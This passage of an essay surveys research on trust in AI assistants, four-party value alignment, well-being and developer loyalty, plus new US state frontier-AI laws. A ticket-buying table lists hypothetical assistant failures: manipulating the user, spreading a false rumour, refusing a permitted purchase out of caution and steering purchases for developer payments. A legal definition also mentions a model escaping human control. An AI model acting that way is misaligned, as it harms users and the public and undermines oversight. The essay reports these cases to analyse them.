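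The method required people to report their trust after every question, and the researchers had little success inferring it from behaviour. It also responded to how much people trusted the model, whether or not that trust was justified. A company could use the same information to reassure customers who were right to be doubtful, and the researchers warn against using it to manipulate people. The experiments covered only trust in the AI's performance. Giving a user reasons for and against a hotel, for example, would not reveal that the hotel had paid to be recommended.

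Design alone is not enough to justify trust in an assistant, because large models can behave in unexpected ways and developers cannot foresee everything people will do with them. Assistants also collect sensitive information, so users need to know how the company will handle it. Manzini and her co-authors suggest that companies publish their principles, set up internal review bodies, use testing teams that are independent of the people building the assistant, and monitor the assistant after release. They also want companies to make "verifiable claims", which are precise enough that someone else could disprove them if they were false.

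A company's own evidence has limits too. The paper mentions Volkswagen, whose diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software detected the tests and cut pollution during them. AI companies may also have good reasons to keep some details secret, and no single company can deal with effects on the whole economy, such as lost jobs. Above all, commercial goals can conflict with users' interests.

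This is why Manzini and colleagues want regulators, auditors, professional bodies and civil society groups to act as "custodians of public trust". These bodies would check companies' monitoring, hold them to account and give users a way to seek redress. Even with these bodies in place, it may be unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong if one company built the underlying model and another turned it into an assistant. Outside bodies also need tests and records to examine, which the other two levels supply.

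Manzini and her co-authors argue that users need less trust when they have more evidence. If a company can demonstrate that its assistant meets a standard, users do not have to take its word for it. Some uncertainty will always remain, so the authors call documentation a signal of trustworthiness rather than full proof. Few users will read a technical safety report, and most will depend on someone who has. With such evidence, these users mostly trust the auditor or regulator instead of the company, which helps only if the auditor or regulator has less reason to mislead them.

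### Developers' employees setting the standard

The 2024 report's conflict of interest is more serious here, because all six authors worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research and proposed how the public should decide whether to trust developers. The paper includes a statement on how the authors' backgrounds may have shaped it, which discusses their reliance on Western philosophy but not their employer.

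Manzini and colleagues leave open the question of how much testing is needed to justify trust, and the objection is strongest here. A company could adopt every organisational practice they suggest and still decide for itself how much testing is enough.

In a footnote, Manzini and her co-authors report the observation that companies often face few concrete consequences for breaking voluntary commitments, while signing up to them can bring immediate benefits to their reputation. This undermines some of the paper's own examples of good practice. If publishing an ethical charter improves a company's reputation whether or not the company follows it, the charter is weak evidence that the company deserves trust. The paper could have ranked the practices by how hard they would be to fake, but it does not.

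Readers can at least check the paper's argument, because it states its premises, whereas they cannot check a company's unpublished safety tests. The paper also calls for outside oversight, which one would not expect a developer to want if it were strict.

### What companies now have to show

Three US states have since attached penalties to some of these commitments. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies mainly to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The legislature found that leading developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them report enough to protect the public. Large developers must now publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about their compliance. Each violation can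 cost them up to $1 million.

A broken promise can therefore have consequences, which were lacking according to the paper's footnote. But each company writes its own framework, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise less. The law also does not require independent audits. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft included annual audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final version dropped them.

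New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains that large developers will have to publish and follow safety frameworks, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services. In the text published by the New York State Senate, legislators say they want more transparency, but that safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care". California's law contains almost the same sentence, so both legislatures accept that disclosure alone will not make the technology safe.

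The Illinois law, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, comes closest to what Manzini and colleagues asked for. Unlike the other two laws, it requires annual independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a "high-level summary" of the audit report. The benefit to users will depend on how much the summaries reveal.

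MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three laws' shared framework as the basis for a national standard. Companies can have good reasons to prefer one set of rules to many, so the endorsement does not show that the rules are weak. What the rules leave out is still worth examining.

The main omission is everyday harm. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve something like a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime committed by the AI without human oversight, or a model escaping human control. The holiday-booking assistant and a chatbot that gives one person dangerous medical advice both fall far below this threshold.

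Users also get little of the redress that Manzini and colleagues wanted. In California only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, and the bill that the Illinois legislature passed gives individuals no right to sue, according to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315*. A traveller who discovered that their assistant had been steering them towards hotels that paid for it would have to seek redress elsewhere, perhaps under consumer protection law.

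## Whose values an assistant should serve: users, developers and society

An assistant that does exactly what its user wants can do harm, because the user may want something bad for themselves or for other people. In the trust paper, Manzini and colleagues made alignment with the user's values and interests a condition of justified trust, but left open whose interests an assistant should serve when the user's own are harmful.

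The 2024 report answers this question in its chapter on value alignment, which Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling wrote without Manzini. She co-wrote the introduction with them, and it calls for assistants that respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society. Her papers on relationships and trust both use this idea. She also co-wrote the report's chapter on well-being.

### Four parties and eight failures

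Researchers had usually treated alignment as a relation between an AI system and one person or one group. Gabriel and Keeling argue that it involves four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. They call this a "tetradic" relationship.

Users have preferences and values, and some will want to use an assistant against other people. Developers mostly want to please users, but those that are companies also want profit, those that are states have national goals, and independent developers may be promoting an ideology or their own reputation. Society includes people who never use an assistant. The assistant also counts as a party because it pursues goals that may differ from everyone else's. Gabriel and Keeling assume that it has no moral standing, so a user who frustrates its goals does not wrong it.

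They consider an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party over another in any of six ways, or if it harms the user or society while benefiting nobody. The trust paper briefly mentions assistants that compete for concert tickets, and the table extends that example to all eight failures.

| Failure | How it could happen with a concert ticket |
|---|---|
| Assistant favoured over user | It talks the user into a less popular concert because that booking is easier to complete |
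| Assistant favoured over society | To finish its task, it gets the user to spread a false rumour that the concert is cancelled |
| User favoured over society | It floods the site with requests and shuts out people who have no assistant |
| Developer favoured over user | It buys from a resale site that pays the developer, though the venue has cheaper seats |
| Developer favoured over society | The developer sells ticket touts a faster version that empties the site in seconds |
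| Society favoured over user | It refuses to buy even one ticket, in case automated buying is unfair to others |
| Harm to the user that benefits nobody | It enters the wrong card details until the bank blocks the card |
| Harm to society that benefits nobody | Thousands of assistants reload the page at once and the site crashes |

Gabriel and Keeling deliberately leave out the case where an assistant favours the user over the developer. Strong privacy protections might deprive a company of valuable data, for example, but in their view this is a commercial problem and not necessarily an ethical one. The developer's profits therefore seem to have little moral weight of their own, even though the developer is one of the four parties.

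The list is useful because failures that look alike need different remedies. A user may end up with an overpriced ticket because of a bug, which better testing could catch. The cause may instead be a hidden payment to the developer, as with the holiday-booking assistant, and better testing probably would not catch that. Gabriel and Keeling say that an assistant must avoid all eight failures to be aligned, but they leave open whether that is enough.

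### Who decides what is disproportionate

Every assistant favours its user to some extent. If it gets its user a ticket, for example, one fewer is left for everyone else. Gabriel and Keeling want assistants to be "loyal but not too loyal", so their view depends almost entirely on when favouring the user becomes disproportionate.

They consider John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which would let people use AI as they wish as long as they do not harm others. The principle does not settle the ticket case, because harm in this sense means injuring people or setting back important interests that they have a right to, and no fan has a right to a particular seat.

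Gabriel and Keeling also doubt that an assistant should simply add up everyone's gains and losses, because people have rights. Suppose a user asks whether a colleague is pregnant, and the assistant could work it out from a shared calendar. The colleague's right to privacy rules out answering, however useful that would be to the user.

Where rights give no answer, Gabriel and Keeling turn to principles that people reach through fair public deliberation and actively endorse. Developers could ask representative groups of citizens, or the communities an assistant affects most, to help write them. The principles could vary with local customs and the task. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling add that AI systems must be justifiable to the people whose lives they affect. A fan without an assistant, for instance, would be owed a reason for losing out.

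The public might well choose a lottery for tickets. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk abstract from the AI & Humanity Lab, builds on Gabriel's earlier work and treats fairness as respecting claims in proportion to their strength, with a role for randomness. If every fan has an equal claim, a lottery gives each an equal chance. But the ticket site would have to run it, so no single assistant could implement the fair solution on its own.

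Other cases are harder because people also disagree about the process. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) finds this approach more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that it replaces the problem of finding the right values with that of defining a fair process. Suppose a teenager asks an assistant to help hide a relationship from religious parents. A national assembly, a panel of psychologists and a group of teenagers would probably write different rules, so the answer depends largely on who deliberates.

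*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) notes that either experts or the affected public could write the principles a model learns from, and that the training method does not determine which. According to CERTAIN's summary, *New AISoLA contribution*, neither approach is sufficient alone, and the paper proposes combining expert judgement, public participation and institutional safeguards. That seems sensible, but someone would still have to decide what happens when the experts and the public disagree.

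In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Matija Franklin suggest that a form of contractualism centred on impartial deliberation could identify principles for AI. Contractualism is the view that moral principles are those people could agree to on fair terms. This approach might reduce the need for actual assemblies, but somebody would still have to decide what impartial people would agree to.

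Daniel Bashir objects more fundamentally that Gabriel's framework starts from liberal-democratic categories. For people who see technology as part of a cosmic and moral order, the question of whose values it should follow may not arise in the same way. People who do not regard public deliberation as a source of authority have little reason to accept its results.

Moving the dispute to the process is still some progress, since people often accept the result of a vote they lost. But they accept it because they agreed to the voting rules beforehand, and no comparable rules exist for an assistant that people use all over the world.

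In practice, developers mostly decide whose values an assistant serves. Gabriel and Keeling acknowledge that companies often choose their principles privately, and that the people who rate a model's answers may differ greatly from its users. TIME's profile *Iason Gabriel* reports that the 2024 report will influence how Google designs its AI systems and the rules for them. That may well improve Google's assistants, but it falls far short of public deliberation.

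### The limits of "helpful, honest and harmless"

In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that assistants should be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling accept that this has worked well for chatbots, but think it is an incomplete standard for assistants that act in the world.

One reason is that its examples miss many harms, including those that build up over a long relationship or arise when assistants interact with each other. It also leaves the user's "interests" undefined. A person's wishes can conflict with their long-term health, and telling an assistant to be helpful does not settle which it should serve.

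Conflicts between people are a bigger problem. An honest answer to one person may expose another's private information, and the framework gives no satisfactory way to choose between their interests. Honesty also matters in the framework mainly because it is useful, which makes it hard to explain what would be wrong with a lie that helped everyone. Even if a company fixed all these gaps, it would still have to explain why it was entitled to write the standard.

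The charge of incompleteness also applies to four-party alignment. Engineers can already train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless by collecting examples of good and bad answers, but they can't do much with an instruction to avoid favouring anyone disproportionately until somebody works out the principles behind it. The objection about conflicts between people is the strongest, because an assistant that books, buys and negotiates for its user will face such conflicts constantly.

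### What users choose and what is good for them

Deciding what to do for a user is hard even when nobody else is affected. Developers rely heavily on revealed preferences, which they infer from what people click on or rate highly. Manzini and colleagues call these a "remote proxy" for the needs and goals that people care about more deeply. People may choose something because they have false information or have adapted to poor options. For example, someone who stays up every night to watch another episode reveals a preference for television over sleep, even if they always regret it the next day.

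The alternative is to serve ideal preferences, the ones a person would have if fully informed and given time to think clearly. Nobody can observe these directly, which is largely why developers rely on clicks instead.

In the report's chapter on well-being, Tomašev, Ktena, Manzini and colleagues describe three philosophical theories of what makes a life go well. According to hedonism, only the balance of pleasure over pain matters, so the extra episode is good for the viewer if the enjoyment outweighs the next day's tiredness. According to desire theories, the episode is good for the viewer if it gives them what they want, which in many versions means what they would want if they were informed, or what fits their plans for their life as a whole. According to objective list theories, some things, such as knowledge and close relationships, are good for people whatever they feel about them.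 Using an objective list requires someone to decide what goes on it, and they may have to overrule people who disagree.

The chapter does not choose between the theories. It calls for developers to be open about which idea of well-being they have built into an assistant, and careful about how they measure it. Health can be an incomplete measure even towards the end of life, for example. The chapter cites a study in which illness explained only 20% of the variation in the well-being people reported. An assistant designed only to improve its elderly users' health could therefore miss most of what matters to them.

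An assistant that pursued its user's long-term good could also become paternalistic. If it refused to play the next episode, it would put its own judgement, or its developer's, above the viewer's. Gabriel and Keeling worry that people who depend on benevolent assistants could lose control of their own lives. They argue that an assistant should benefit users when asked and in the way users expect, and Manzini and colleagues adopt this view. For example, the viewer could ask the assistant in the afternoon to argue against another episode after midnight. Manzini and her co-authors compare this to shared decision-making in medicine, where the doctor contributes medical knowledge and the patient contributes their values and circumstances.

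This works well for people who know what they want help with, but it does less for those who never ask, perhaps because a flattering assistant has given them no reason to. Manzini and colleagues also point out that people often accept default settings without reading the terms. The company that sets the default may therefore decide whether most users' assistants ever challenge them.

An assistant can also change what its users want. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) observe that alignment research has traditionally treated human goals as stable and independent of the AI system. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean aligning a system with a person's goals while accounting for how the system and the person's social and psychological life influence each other. If a companion gradually makes someone want more of its company,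 satisfying that desire can look like success. In Kirk's later steering trial, some participants became more distressed at parting from a model while liking it less, so asking them what they wanted might have produced conflicting answers.

The well-being chapter has a simpler example of how people's adaptation can hide a problem. Researchers gave some people deliberately worsened versions of a search engine. These users succeeded as often as people using the original because they changed how they searched, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the fault.

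Großmann extends the concern to whole societies, because widespread use of AI may change the norms by which people judge it. This is also a problem for public deliberation, since citizens who meet to write principles for assistants may already have formed some of their views with an assistant's help.

### Agents acting in the world

Manzini returned to these questions in a *Nature* commentary, *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025). She and her co-authors suggest a simple starting limit: an agent should not do anything that would be illegal for its user to do. This would prevent automated bulk buying of tickets only in countries that ban it, and they accept that the law is often silent or unclear. They give the example of an anxious user who describes troubling symptoms. General health information would help, but a tailored diagnosis could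 do harm because the agent cannot pick up the subtle signs that a doctor would.

Agents can also make mistakes while trying to follow instructions. In another of the commentary's examples, a lawyer asks an assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback, and it sends the brief outside the in-house team. Checking with the lawyer first would have prevented the breach, but an assistant that checks everything is of little use. The authors suggest check-ins for high-stakes decisions, logs of what agents do, and ways to correct mistakes.

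The 2024 paper on relationships had already asked developers to take responsibility for users' needs and limit the harm if a service ends. The commentary also asks them to acknowledge a duty of care to users who may invest emotionally or financially in AI companions, say clearly how long a system will last, and let users take their data elsewhere.

Some of what they anticipated has since happened. An opinion piece in Undark (2026) describes agents that publish content, make phone calls and open cryptocurrency wallets. According to the piece, OpenClaw, a system that gives agents lasting memory and broad permissions, is often used by people who do not understand the security implications.

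As more people use agents, the agents will have to deal with each other more often. The trust paper describes a "commitment problem", in which one assistant commits first and forces another into a worse choice. For example, an assistant might reserve the last four adjacent seats and refuse to release any, so that another user's family has to sit apart. Collective action problems also arise, because each user could gain if their assistant alone refused to cooperate.

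Großmann argues that systems which are each aligned can still produce a harmful whole. The list of eight failures can be used to classify the result, such as a crashed ticket site, as harm to society, but it is less useful for finding who was at fault if every assistant made only a reasonable number of requests. The *Nature* paper proposes remedies beyond the individual assistant, including shared technical standards, industry-wide incident reporting and "regulatory agents" that monitor other agents. It also calls for long-term randomised trials of how agents affect people.

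### Loyalty to the user

Companies already need rules for when an assistant's instructions conflict. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes the "chain of command" in OpenAI's published model specification. As of August 2025, a model was to follow the platform's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's, and then any other guidelines. "Developer" here means a business that builds a product on OpenAI's model, but Gabriel and Keeling would call both the platform and these businesses developers.

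OpenAI's order ranks instructions, whereas four-party alignment is about interests. A platform could use its place at the top to protect users from the businesses below it, or to protect people who are not using the assistant. Those people give no instructions, so their protection depends entirely on the higher-ranking rules.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a customer asks a shop's assistant about a competitor's product, and the approved reply steers them to the shop's own products. This need not be disproportionate, because most people expect a shop to promote its own goods. The same reply would betray a customer who thought the assistant was working for them.

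*AI Agents and the Law* proposes that agents should instead be loyal to the person they act for, unless that would break the law. Under this rule, an assistant could not take secret payments from a ticket resale site, but it could take every ticket it legally could for its user, which is why Manzini and colleagues say an assistant's loyalty to its user may have limits.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, places the duty of loyalty on the developer. Lange, one of the 2024 report's 57 authors, starts from the failure where an assistant serves the developer at the user's expense. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has committed to acting in another person's interest and has power over things that matter to that person. Lange argues that developers make this commitment by designing an assistant that seems attentive to its user's interests and invites long-term reliance.

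A trustee who invests a client's money in a business the trustee profits from has done wrong even if the investment succeeds. Likewise, a developer that let payments from a resale site shape its assistant's choices would breach its duty even if that site were the cheapest. This standard is stricter than asking whether the assistant disproportionately favoured the developer. It is also easier to check, because an auditor could look for the payment without working out what every user lost.

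The duty would be demanding for companies that train assistants to keep people engaged. Lange says they must remove the conflict of interest if they can, or else stop it from influencing their decisions. If they can do neither, they must give up the conflicted activity. But Lange's account covers only what a developer owes each user, and it leaves conflicts between users for later work. If two customers of the same company ask their assistants to book the last seat, the company owes both of them loyalty, so that duty doesn't determine who should get the seat.
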